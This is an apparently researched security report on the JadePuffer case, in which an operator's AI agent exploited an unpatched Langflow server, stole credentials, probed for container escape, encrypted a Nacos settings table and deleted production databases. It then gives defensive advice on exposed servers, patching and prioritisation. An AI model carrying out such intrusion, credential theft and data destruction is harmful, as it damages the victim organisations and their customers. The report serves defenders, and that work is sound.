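# Defending cloud systems against AI-run attacks: lessons from the JadePuffer ransomware case

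## What happened in the JadePuffer attacks and what the evidence shows

JadePuffer is the cloud security company Sysdig's name for an extortionist whose AI agent attacked an unnamed organisation's database server in June 2026. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next one. The agent broke into one server, searched it for passwords, then moved to a second server, where it encrypted settings, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. Sysdig published its account on 1 July 2026. On 20 July it reported that the same operator had returned with ransomware that targeted AI model files.

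Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, wrote both accounts. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) assessed the June attack as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware" and classed the operator as an agentic threat actor, meaning an attacker whose capability comes from an AI agent rather than a manually operated toolkit. The name JadePuffer refers to the human attacker and the agent together. Some later coverage uses it for the agent alone, which makes it less clear what the human did and what the agent did.

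Clark says none of the individual techniques was new or sophisticated. Most worked because somebody had left a known flaw unpatched, a default password unchanged or an administrator's login open to the internet.

### Servers, containers, credentials and ransomware

A server is a computer that responds to requests sent over a network. In the cloud, it is usually part of a larger machine, rented from a company such as Amazon or Google. Anyone can send requests to a server with a public internet address, so it needs a way to tell its owner's requests from a stranger's. It usually does this by checking a credential, which is a password or a long random string (a key or token) that one program sends to another.

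Cloud software tends to consist of many programs that call each other, and each needs credentials for the others. These credentials are stored in configuration files, databases and environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An intruder who can run commands on a server can often read all of these and use the credentials to break into other machines, which is called lateral movement.

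Companies often run programs in containers, which are isolated packages that share a host machine. The isolation should confine an intruder to one container, but it fails if the program inside can reach the container system's control channel. In Docker, a widely used container system, that channel is the Docker socket. Anyone who can write to it can create a new container with full access to the host.

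Ransomware encrypts a victim's files or databases so that nobody can read them without a key, and leaves a note demanding payment for the key. Many gangs also copy the data first (exfiltration) and threaten to publish it. Until recently, a skilled person had to carry out these steps at the keyboard or write the script that the malware followed.

### The first campaign

The attacker got in through Langflow, open-source software for building applications on top of language models. Users assemble a workflow on the screen, and Langflow runs it, calling models, databases and cloud services. Clark says such servers are attractive to attackers because they often hold credentials for all those services, and because people often set them up quickly without network controls.

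One of Langflow's functions checks code that users submit. In older versions this function does not require a login, so a stranger can use it to run any Python code on the server. This type of flaw is called remote code execution, and this one is catalogued as CVE-2025-3248. Langflow's developers fixed it in version 1.3.0, according to The Hacker News (2026), and in May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* dates the fix to April 2025, so the server that JadePuffer entered had missed an available update for more than a year.

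The agent carried out the rest of the attack through this one flawed function. It sent its payloads, each a piece of code or a command for the target to run, as Python programs, and Sysdig captured them. Clark's report gives clock times for some of the payloads but no date. *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, an article in the security news outlet CyberScoop that draws on an interview with Clark, places the attack in late June 2026. Clark also mentions one behaviour that recurred in sessions weeks apart, so the operator had probably been visiting for some time before the destructive session or kept visiting after it.

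The agent first identified which user account it had, what else was running on the machine and which networks the machine could reach. It then searched the environment for keys to the AI services of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database logins. The search for cloud credentials covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also explicitly named the Chinese providers Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The agent copied credentials, keys and user records from Langflow's own database into local files, read through them and deleted the files.

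The agent next scanned the internal network for other services and tried default passwords on them. One attempt succeeded, on a MinIO installation that still had its factory login, a single word that serves as both user name and password. MinIO is an object storage program that organisations use for backups, application data and AI models. It keeps files in named "buckets", much as Amazon's S3 service does. The agent listed the buckets and prioritised two, one with the records of an infrastructure-building tool and another with internal configuration. From the configuration bucket, it fetched two files whose names suggested credentials, and one contained a key pair for another service.

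To keep its access, the agent added a scheduled task on the Langflow server that contacted the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

The agent's real target was a separate production server that was also open to the internet. The server ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba service that stores settings for many cooperating programs and helps them find each other. The agent logged in to MySQL as root, the account with full administrator rights. Sysdig did not see where it got the password.

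The agent then attacked Nacos in several ways at once. It used a login bypass known since 2021. It also forged a login token with Nacos's default signing key, which has been public since 2020. And because it already controlled the database where Nacos keeps its user accounts, it could add a new administrator there directly.

Clark's report contradicts itself about the forged token. Its closing lessons list an unchanged default signing key among the weaknesses the attack relied on, and The Hacker News repeats this. But in the report's detailed evidence, the forgery attempt got the reply "custom secret in use", and the agent then abandoned the method. If that detail is right, the owner had changed the key and the protection worked, though this mattered little because the root login to the database offered a way around it.

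Once it had an administrator account, the agent spent about eight minutes testing whether it could break out of the database into the underlying machine. It used MySQL's functions for reading and writing files to look for the Docker socket and other signs of a container, and checked whether it could load additional code into the database. Clark describes these probes as the usual steps before a container escape but reports no escape. The agent cleaned up its test files and wrote a small marker that the cleanup was done.

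To extort the victim, the agent used MySQL's built-in encryption function to make an encrypted copy of all 1,342 settings stored in Nacos, then deleted the original table and the table of earlier versions. Programs that rely on Nacos read their settings from it, so losing one table can disable many of them. The agent created a table named README_RANSOM containing the demand, a Bitcoin address and a Proton email address. Two minutes later it inserted the note again, this time with the exact count. The agent had displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so paying the ransom would not have gotten the victim the key.

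Finally, the agent moved from deleting rows to deleting entire databases. Their names, partly blacked out in Clark's report, suggest that they held customer records, user accounts, invitations, loyalty points and a content management system. One comment in the code labeled them "high-ROI" databases, as if ranking them by return on investment, and another identified one as the largest and marked it for deletion too. The code also included a claim that the data was already safe on another of the attacker's servers, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

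### The second campaign

In July the operator returned to the same Langflow server through the same flaw. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent again collected credentials, found that it could reach the Docker socket and, when an attempt to download a program failed, wrote a series of scripts to break out of the container and run that program on the host. The program was ENCFORGE, compiled ransomware whose target list includes model files, training datasets and the indexes that AI applications search. Clark attributes both campaigns to one operator mainly because ENCFORGE's ransom note gave the same Proton address as the June note. This is good evidence, but it is weaker because Sysdig had already published the address in its first report, so anyone could have copied it. A copycat is less likely because the attacker returned to the same server from a source address that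 also appears in the first report. Clark names no organisation that lost files to ENCFORGE.

### Evidence that a model drove the work

Sysdig never saw the agent itself. It saw what arrived at the Langflow server and inferred the sender from that.

The most visible sign of AI involvement is the commentary in the payloads, which explains in plain English what each step is for and why one database should go before another. Clark argues that people don't annotate a command they will use only once, whereas language models do so by default. This is persuasive evidence that a language model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that one directed the attack, because a person who asked a chatbot for a script and ran it by hand would leave the same comments.

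Speed is more direct evidence on that question. Clark's best example is the creation of the fake Nacos administrator, and the report gives the UTC time of each step.

| Time | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Inserted a new administrator account with a scrambled ("hashed") password |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in with the account; the login failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried the Nacos default login, and at the same time prepared a new hash for a simpler password |
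| 19:35:07 | Sent a corrected payload: deleted the account, computed the hash by another method and created the account again |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in successfully |

Nacos stores a hash of each password and compares it with the hash of what the user types. The first payload ran a separate program to compute the hash. If that program could not find the library it needed, it would have returned nothing, leaving the account's password hash blank. The corrected payload loaded the library directly and printed its version number to confirm it was there.

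Nearly every report of the case repeats the figure of 31 seconds, which is the time from the failed login at 19:34:36 to the corrected payload at 19:35:07. The login succeeded 11 seconds later, 42 seconds after the failure. The 31-second figure measures the repair of one step, not the duration of the break-in or the encryption, or how long a defender had to react. The attack included a search of the Langflow server and about eight minutes of probing in the database before the encryption, and either could have raised an alarm. The timestamps therefore do not support the claim by Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* that the time between the first detection signal and material damage now amounts to seconds.

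The 31 seconds support Clark's claim that no unaided person was typing. In that time, a person would have had to read the failure, work out a cause, write 15 lines of code and send them, with another test in between. Someone relaying messages to a chatbot might manage it once, although gaps of 12 and 19 seconds leave little time for copying and pasting.

The evidence that the agent diagnosed the fault correctly is weaker. The corrected payload changed both the password and the hashing method, so its success does not show which had been the problem, and Clark's explanation of the blank hash is conditional. Trying two plausible fixes at once is sensible, but slightly less impressive than the exact diagnosis that the report credits to the agent.

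The other repairs are harder to explain as the work of an ordinary attack script, which might contain one such fallback written in advance. When the MinIO server returned data in a different format from the one requested, the next payload read the new format. When a command to delete a database failed because other tables depended on it, the next payload turned off the dependency check, repeated the deletion and turned the check back on. A programmer could have foreseen any one of these problems, but hardly all of them for a server nobody had yet explored. Sysdig counted more than 600 distinct payloads, each with a purpose, over what Clark calls a compressed window, though Clark does not give its length.

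Sysdig does not conclude that every attack through Langflow is run by an AI model. Five days before the first JadePuffer report, Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, described another intruder who used different flaws in the same software and concluded that no model was involved. That intruder repeated the same steps in the same order on every visit, and tried about five times to download a program from a server that did not respond, without changing course. The case offers a comparison with JadePuffer because it shows how a fixed script behaves when a step fails.

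Clark gives two more pieces of evidence. One is that the agent read ordinary text presented by the target and then did something that makes sense only if it had understood the text. Clark does not say what the text was or what the agent did. A scanning program would have ignored the text, so this is evidence against a fixed script, but a human intruder could also have read it.

The remaining item, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, is hard to see as evidence of anything yet. The address is the standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so it appears often in the text that language models train on. A model asked to write a ransom note could easily produce it from memory. But it is a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin and has 737 transactions, and its owner transfers every deposit out immediately. Either the model made up a payment address that happens to belong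 to a stranger, or the operator supplied a real one. Clark lists the address among four "independent lines of evidence" for a model's involvement, but says in the same passage that Sysdig cannot determine which explanation is correct.

In *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, Sysdig strategist Crystal Morin (2026) gives a test for telling an autonomous agent from a person who consults a model at every turn. She writes that the person leaves gaps in the timeline while thinking, and the agent does not pause. The test is sensible, and Sysdig has the data to apply it. But the published report on the first campaign gives a full set of times only for the password repair, so outsiders cannot look for pauses in the rest of the session.

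Together, the comments, the speed and the variety of the repairs make it very likely that a model wrote the payloads and chose most of them in response to what it found. They do not show what the model had been told to do. Clark says that Sysdig could not see the agent's configuration or its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The traffic would look much the same whether the operator had written "make money from this server" or a page of detailed orders.

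For the same reason, nobody outside the operation knows which model the agent used. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models in use, but the only evidence it gives is that the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini while gathering information. Clark's report says the agent searched for those keys on the Langflow server. That doesn't show that the agent used those companies' models, so the claim needs better evidence.

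### What the human did

Sysdig describes the agent's work as "end-to-end", meaning from the break-in to the ransom note. Clark told CyberScoop that a human set up the operation, chose the victim, pointed the operation at it, and provided the infrastructure, which consisted of one server for issuing commands and another for stolen data. Morin likewise writes that a human pointed the AI at a target and the AI did the rest.

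The agent had working root credentials for the MySQL server, but Sysdig did not record it stealing them, and Clark reports that their origin is unknown. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained them in an earlier compromise, and ITPro states as fact that the human found them. An earlier break-in is a reasonable guess, but the operator could also have bought the password from another criminal, or it may have been weak enough to guess in a session that Sysdig did not capture.

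How the agent got the root login matters because the login was the most valuable thing the attacker had. It gave access to the data and a way around Nacos's own protections. If a person supplied it, the agent skipped what is often the hardest part of such an attack, and the case is weaker evidence of how far an agent can get on its own.

Aaron Walton, a threat intelligence analyst at the security company Expel, objected early on that many second-hand reports focused on the language model and lost sight of the operator, even though Sysdig had named the operator and not the model (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). He worried partly about blame, since a model can't answer for crimes as people can, and partly about needless fear of attacks that pick their own targets. His complaint has some basis. WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, an entry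 in the security firm's threat catalogue, describes JadePuffer as deploying ransomware "across the network" without human intervention, while Clark describes the encryption of one service's settings on one database server.

Walton also thinks that this operator was an amateur, because nobody made sure that the key survived when the agent encrypted the data, and because the operator provided no Bitcoin address of their own. The second reason is weaker than Walton suggests, since the note did contain an address and its owner has not been established. The lost key is stronger evidence, because victims have little reason to pay an extortionist once they hear from other victims that the data cannot be returned.

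If Walton is right, the case supports Clark's broader claim that carrying out a ransomware attack now takes only the money to run an agent, rather than skill. The agent enabled an unskilled person to destroy a production database, but not to run a working extortion business. The operator's incompetence made things worse for the organisation that lost its settings and databases.

The second campaign makes the operator look less like an amateur. Walton wrote on 6 July, two weeks before Sysdig described ENCFORGE, which has a proper scheme for keeping the decryption key. The operator may have learned from the first attempt, bought the program or had a model write it. Clark interprets the change as investment in reusable tools, which is consistent with the evidence but leaves open who built them.

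### Whether the Langflow server was a decoy

Two words in Clark's first report suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy rather than an ordinary company's machine. A decoy is a system that researchers or defenders set up so that any use of it reveals an intruder. Clark writes that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", and that the system logged it as a captured artifact. A jail is a closed-off environment in which a program can act without touching anything real. Clark also describes the text that the agent read and acted on as "planted".

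Other details also suggest that the server was a decoy. Sysdig captured the full content of hundreds of payloads and could see what some of them returned. After Sysdig published its findings, the operator got back into the same Langflow server through the same flaw, which a company that had just learned of a break-in would presumably have fixed. Sysdig also runs decoys of this type. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes how, within hours of the announcement of a different Langflow flaw in March, the company put a fleet of vulnerable Langflow servers online with several cloud providers and monitored them for attacks.

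Neither Clark nor any of the press reports says outright that the JadePuffer server was one of these, so this is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

If the Langflow server was a decoy, the MinIO store with its default password and the file of credentials were probably bait. The agent's search would still show what such an attacker looks for and how fast it gets through a server, but not that a real organisation had left those things exposed. A decoy would also explain why Sysdig did not see the agent take the root password for MySQL, since the database would have belonged to somebody else and been connected to the Langflow server only by the attacker's use of one to reach the other. The Decoder reports that Shane Barney, the security chief of Keeper Security, called the case a failure of credential management at machine speed. That description fits the database server, whose root account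 anybody with the password could use from the internet, but it fits the Langflow server only if that server was real.

If the Langflow server was a decoy, Sysdig would have seen the commands leaving it and some of the replies, but would not have had a view from inside the victim's network. Clark's wording fits this, as the report repeatedly uses the phrase "captured payloads show" to describe what the agent did to the database. The report does not cover what the victim found afterwards, whether it had copies of its settings, or whether it paid.

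### One company's account

Nearly everything known about JadePuffer comes from Sysdig, as WatchGuard notes in its own entry. The Decoder found no confirmation from the victim, the police or any other security firm, and pointed out that Sysdig sells products for detecting this sort of attack. Clark's recommendations include runtime detection, which means watching what programs do while they run and raising an alert on suspicious behaviour. The advice may be good, but Sysdig has a commercial interest in it because runtime detection is its line of business.

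Later mentions of the case add less evidence than their number suggests. The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, and the page carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's views. In late August Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast devoted an episode to the attack, but the guests were Clark and Morin, so it added no second source. The episode's notes, in N2K CyberWire's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), use the more cautious wording "one of the first documented cases".

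The softer wording is easier to defend. The Hacker News lists several predecessors, each of which falls short of JadePuffer in some way. In August 2025 researchers at the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first ransomware powered by AI, but it turned out to be a laboratory prototype from New York University. Around the same time the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, but a human was directing the tool. In November 2025 Anthropic described a largely autonomous spying operation linked to the Chinese state. In May 2026, according to Morin, Sysdig watched an agent go from first break-in to stealing an internal database in under an hour. The claim that JadePuffer was first therefore rests on its combination of a real victim, ransomware and an agent that chose the steps. Other companies may have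 seen similar attacks and not reported them.

There are still reasons to take Sysdig's account seriously. Clark published extracts of the code, the timestamps of the repair, and the addresses and table names that other defenders can search for in their own records. The report also includes details that a company seeking a sensational story would have left out, such as the doubt about the Bitcoin address, the unknown source of the password and the lack of proof that any data was taken. The events are also plausible, since they required only a server more than a year behind on its updates, an administrator account open to the internet, and a model able to write short programs and read error messages.

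The evidence is weakest on how common such attacks are. Clark told CyberScoop that Sysdig had not yet seen JadePuffer attack other victims. The July report mentions labels in the attacker's commands, which Clark interprets as a way to track one target within a larger fleet, but it identifies no other target.

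## Finding and closing exposed servers

The first campaign destroyed data on a database server that accepted its administrator's login from anywhere on the internet. Fixing the Langflow server would not have protected that database, because the attacker already had the password and could have connected from any other machine. The two servers may not have had the same owner.

Defenders first list everything reachable from the internet, then disconnect whatever does not need to be, patch what remains, replace default passwords and keys, and finally test from outside. Disconnecting comes before patching because it also protects against flaws that nobody has announced yet.

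### Listing what the internet can reach

An inventory starts with the public addresses that a company rents or owns. A server program listens for connections on a numbered port, usually 3306 for MySQL and 9000 for MinIO. The inventory should record which ports accept connections, the program and version using each one, and who is responsible for that program. The cloud provider's console gives a first list. A scan from outside the company's network often adds to that list by finding what the firewall actually lets through.

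Attackers can get much of this list without touching the company's network. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Information Security Buzz that anyone can query Shodan, a search engine for devices with open ports, and find exposed Langflow or Nacos servers in seconds. Defenders can run the same search on their company's addresses.

Servers outside the accounts that the IT department controls are harder to find. AI tools are a common case, since one developer can rent a machine, install Langflow and connect it to company data in an afternoon. *Defaulting on tech debt* (Graslie, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, in which 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The survey does not show how many of those agents strangers could reach. Expense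 claims for cloud hosting and unexplained charges from AI providers can reveal such machines. Graslie, a researcher at Sysdig, recommends listing AI assistants and agents in the same inventory as servers, each with an owner.

She also describes the Langflow server in the JadePuffer case as an asset nobody was tracking. That is doubtful, because Sysdig was probably running it as a decoy. Real untracked Langflow servers certainly exist, but it is unclear how many. Clark says that many Langflow installations remain open to the internet but gives no number.

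Test servers are especially easy to forget. Web developers run Vite on their own machines to preview a site, and one start-up option opens Vite to the network. On 10 November 2026 its developers announced a flaw that let strangers run code on any Vite server opened this way. HoneyLabs' *Exposed Vite dev servers are being hunted for .env files* reports that attacks reached a monitoring company's decoys five days later. One address sent 553 requests in 37 seconds and tried the exploit on 39 ports. The code it sent searched the machine for passwords and AI keys.

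### Why closing a port outlasts patching

The owner needs to know who needs to connect to each program in the inventory. Nacos and MinIO serve a company's own programs, MySQL serves those programs and a few administrators, and Langflow mostly serves the people who build workflows. None of them normally needs to accept connections from the public internet. The owner can set the program to listen only on a private address, or have the firewall admit only listed sources. Staff can then connect through a VPN, an encrypted link into the company's network. Even unpatched, Vite's flaw was harmless on a server that accepted connections only from its own machine.

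A patch can quickly become insufficient, as happened with Langflow. Version 1.3.0 closed JadePuffer's way in by requiring a login for the code-checking function. In March 2026 the developers disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-33017, in a function that serves workflows an owner has made public. That function has to work without a login, but it also accepted workflows sent by strangers and ran any Python code in them.

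SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that attackers tried this flaw on Sysdig's decoys within 20 hours of its disclosure and first stole data just under 25 hours after it. No ready-made exploit was on GitHub at the time. According to CSO Online's *Attackers exploit critical Langflow RCE within hours as CISA sounds alarm* (2026), Sysdig concluded that the advisory contained enough detail to build one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and gave federal agencies until 8 April, 22 days after the disclosure, to patch it.

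More attacks followed in the summer. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) describes CVE-2026-9198, a combination of weaknesses that let strangers run code and that attackers were already using. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reports attacks through CVE-2026-0768, which also lets strangers run Python code. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counts 275 addresses that tried to read files from Langflow servers between 19 and 31 August through a flaw fixed in version 1.7.1. Owners who kept Langflow off the public internet would have been out of reach of all these attackers, even if they hadn't followed the announcements.

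Attackers do not always move within hours. CrowdSec saw its first attack on the file-reading flaw on 19 August, four months after version 1.9.0 strengthened the same function a second time. Monthly patching would have protected an owner from that attack, but it would have been far too slow in March.

Some servers have to stay partly public, such as those that offer a Langflow workflow to customers. Clark recommends keeping the code-checking function off the internet, and a proxy in front of the server can do this by passing on only the requests that customers need to make. But this filter would not have protected these servers from the March attacks, which exploited a flaw in the function that serves public workflows, so their owners also need to patch quickly.

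### Patching Langflow

Langflow 1.13.0 was the only version without known critical flaws as of 2 November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). IBM, which receives Langflow's vulnerability reports, announced two critical flaws on 28 October. One lets strangers bypass the login, and the other lets them run code. Both affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and IBM offers no workaround. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0, so owners can't tell from the release date which one is safe. The developer of a public tool that tests for the login flaw gives a narrower affected range, 1.5.0 to 1.11.4, but IBM's range is safer to use.

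The login flaw comes from a convenience setting called automatic login, which was on by default before version 1.13 and signs visitors in as superusers without a password. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that earlier fixes shortened these sessions but still gave one to anyone who asked. The setting also undermines the 2025 patch, which requires a login for the code-checking function, because the server logs everyone in. Owners should turn the setting off, but IBM's bulletin does not say whether that makes an older version safe.

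An owner who relied on KEV would have had no reason to upgrade to 1.13.0. As of 30 October, the catalogue listed six other Langflow flaws but neither of these two. It also did not list the file-reading flaw on 27 August, although CrowdSec had been recording attacks for eight days. A KEV listing is strong evidence that attackers use a flaw, but they may also be using unlisted flaws.

The Hacker News advises owners to back up the database, the secret key and uploaded files before upgrading. It also advises them to set up password sign-in for the existing account, because Langflow 1.13 turns off automatic login. An owner who cannot get back in should follow Langflow's recovery steps rather than reinstall, which can permanently delete the workflows.

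A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed. The file-reading flaw exposed the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens, and anyone who copied that key can still forge a login after the upgrade if the key stays the same. CrowdSec therefore tells owners to replace the key after upgrading. JadePuffer's agent also left a scheduled task on the Langflow server, which upgrading Langflow would not have removed. CSO Online reports that Sysdig advises treating any Langflow server that was exposed while vulnerable as potentially compromised. The safest course is to build a new server, check the workflows before moving them over, and replace every credential the old server held.

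### Default passwords and keys

A default key can be as dangerous as a default password. When a user logs in, Nacos issues a token that names the user and is signed with a secret key. It accepts the token on later requests if the signature is correct, so anyone who knows the key can create a valid token for any user without a password. Clark says many installations still use the published default key.

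He advises setting a new key, upgrading to a release that forces owners to choose their own, and keeping Nacos off the internet. The upgrade should also close the 2021 login bypass. None of this would have protected the Nacos server in the first campaign, because the agent could add its own administrator account through the database, so fixing the database was more urgent.

Updating MySQL would not have kept the agent out, because it logged in with a valid password. Clark recommends never exposing a database's administrative account to the internet, limiting which addresses can connect to management ports, and using a strong, unique password. MySQL can restrict the addresses each account logs in from, so an owner can limit root to logins from the server itself even when an application elsewhere needs the database. Nacos should have its own MySQL account, with rights only to its own tables.

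The MinIO server still accepted its factory login, but it was reachable only from inside the network, so a scan from the internet would not have found it. The owner should change the login at installation and scan from inside the network for any servers that still use the default.

Many vulnerability scanners compare version numbers with a list of known flaws. A fully updated MinIO server that still has its default login passes this kind of scan, as does an updated MySQL server whose root account accepts connections from anywhere on the internet. To find these problems, the scanner has to try default logins and check which administrative accounts accept connections from outside.

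### Testing from outside

The last step is to retry each opening and confirm that it is closed. The tester should use a connection outside the company's network, such as a mobile phone's, because firewalls often allow traffic from office addresses. Some tests also need repeating from an ordinary machine inside the network.

| System | Test from outside | Test from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | The server should not answer. If it must stay public, the code-checking function should refuse anyone without a login, and the server should not grant a login automatically | An older version should not be running anywhere |
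| MySQL | Port 3306 should not answer | Root should not be able to log in from another machine |
| Nacos | The server should not answer | It should reject a token signed with the published key |
| MinIO | The server should not answer | The factory login should fail |

The tests need repeating, ideally every week, because a new test server or a temporary firewall rule can undo the work without anybody noticing.

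### Whether neglected servers are now worth attacking

Owners often leave old flaws unfixed on servers that hold little of value because they assume no skilled attacker will bother with them. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told Information Security Buzz that this assumption no longer holds. He argues that an agent can find an exposed server and combine several old flaws for pennies, which makes it worthwhile to attack forgotten systems that were never worth a person's time. Clark makes a similar argument and adds that an attacker who runs the agent on stolen AI credentials pays almost nothing.

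Suppose, for illustration, that one neglected server in 500 earns an attacker $1,000, so each is worth $2 on average. Ten minutes of a person's time on each server, at $30 an hour, costs $5, so the attacker loses money. An agent that uses 50 cents' worth of model time per server makes a profit.

However, simple scripts made some neglected servers worth attacking long before agents existed. Clark himself mentions older MySQL extortion campaigns that reused the same contact addresses across thousands of victims. A script is enough when every victim has the same security hole and the same kind of data. An agent is more useful when servers differ and the attacker has to look around and decide what to do next.

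JadePuffer is weak evidence for the economic argument, because a human chose the victim and a production database is not a low-value target. In a broader review in August 2026, Graslie examined eight publicly documented operations that used AI, from a spying campaign against about 30 targets to experimental malware that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code. She found that AI had contributed nothing new to the break-in in any of them. Where the way in was documented, it was an ordinary one, such as a known flaw or stolen credentials, and the model took over afterwards. All the attack techniques she found were already in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of such techniques.

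This supports the advice to keep fixing ordinary weaknesses. But the review covers only eight cases, two of them Sysdig's own, and how the attackers got in is not documented for all of them, so AI could have helped with some break-ins. More recent evidence about attackers' methods also supports the advice. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracked campaigns run by autonomous agents and found that the agents used standard tools.

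In November, researchers at Google reported a case in which AI did more of the break-in than Graslie had found in August. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which the researchers found on a server its operator had left exposed. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, works out what flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes Google as saying this was the first time it had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop".

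A vendor had already fixed the flaws. In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) reports Google's explanation that a patch gives a model a limited amount of code to study, whereas hunting for an unknown flaw is open-ended. Attackers can therefore use each patch to locate the flaw it fixes. The article also reports that researchers used language models to write working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut print servers within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on models hit hundreds of organisations.

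How well exploit_agent worked is less clear. The same server held victims' data, but some of it may have been stolen using password-guessing scripts that were also there, and press accounts do not identify which victims were breached with AI-written exploits. Many such exploits fail. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of a patch for two PHP flaws in October, and most did not work.

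Sherlock also says that the time between exposure and attack has shrunk to almost nothing. He overstates this, since it ranged from under a day to several months in the cases above, but owners cannot know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit quickly. Attackers also keep trying old flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a tracking page for the flaw that JadePuffer used, includes a November 2026 social media post reporting that an address linked to an AI-agent campaign had just tried the flaw on a decoy, more than a year and a half after the fix.

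Most companies keep a register of known flaws they have decided to accept. As a first step, Graslie recommends taking the ten oldest and asking whether accepting them still makes sense if an attack takes a little model time rather than weeks of skilled work.

### Deciding what to fix first

Companies usually have more to fix than they can manage in a week. Many rank the list by CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. The score describes the flaw, though, and says nothing about whether anyone can reach the server that has it. The cases above support a different order:

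1. Anything that a stranger on the internet could take over now, whether through a flaw that needs no account, a default login or an open administrator account. The owner should disconnect it the same day and repair it afterwards.
2. Anything that an intruder already inside the network could take over in the same way. The owner should fix it within the week.
3. Everything else, in the normal patching cycle.

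Within each group, servers that hold credentials for other systems come first. After that, evidence of attacks should count for more than the severity score. Low-value data is not a good reason to move a server down the list, since an attacker may want the server only to reach other systems.

Four imaginary servers show how this works.

| Server | Who could take it over | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|
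| A Langflow test server with a public address, neither used nor updated since spring | Anyone on the internet | First: switch it off today, then replace the credentials it held |
| A fully patched MySQL server with root open to the internet | Anyone who has or guesses the password | Second: close the port today |
| An internal MinIO server with its factory login, holding backups and configuration files | Anyone inside the network | Third: change the login this week |
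| An internal wiki with a flaw that scores 9.8 and is listed in KEV | Anyone inside the network who has an exploit | Fourth: patch it this week |

The wiki comes after MinIO only because the MinIO server holds other systems' credentials. If the wiki contained passwords and MinIO held only product photographs, the wiki would come first.

Ranking the servers by flaw score would have tied the wiki and the Langflow server for first and left out MySQL and MinIO, which have no flaw to score. Software that tracks flaws by CVE number would also have missed a developer's exposed Vite server, which belongs in the first group. The Vite flaw still had no CVE number when HoneyLabs described the attacks on 23 November.

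## Limiting what a compromised server can reach

Some servers will stay exposed longer than they should, and some will be patched only after attackers have reached them. So defenders also need to plan for an intruder who can already run code on one server, and decide in advance what else that intruder can reach.

An intruder on a Langflow server can reach everything the server can, unless the owner has limited its access. According to Langflow's *Security* documentation page, code written in the editor has full access to the server process, its files and its network, and the owner is responsible for isolation. Langflow's sandbox setting covers only two components that run Python, according to Langflow's *Block custom components*. Custom components run inside the server process, so the limits have to come from the container, the cloud account and the network.

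### From a notebook to a cluster's passwords

*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes how an AI agent used this kind of access on 29 May 2026. Sysdig recorded the activity about a month before it published its first report on JadePuffer. The server ran marimo, a program for writing and running Python in a browser, and a flaw let strangers open a command line on the server.

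The agent began by checking, in one batch, whether it was in a container, which rights the container had, and whether it could reach the Docker socket, the cloud provider's metadata service or a Kubernetes token. Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. It keeps passwords and keys in records called Secrets, and by default it gives each container a token for identifying itself to the cluster.

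The agent had access to the Docker socket and used it to start containers with the host's whole disk attached and to read the host's password hashes and a private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other servers. The containers used an image already on the host, so a ban on downloading images would not have stopped the agent.

The agent then used the Kubernetes token to read Secrets from the cluster one after another. They held database logins, AWS keys, an OpenAI key and more SSH keys. Clark says the agent read every Secret in the cluster, but the code in the report reads only one namespace, a named division of a cluster.

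The token was in the marimo container from the start, so the agent could get the Secrets without the Docker socket. Removing the socket would not have protected them, so the token and the socket need separate fixes.

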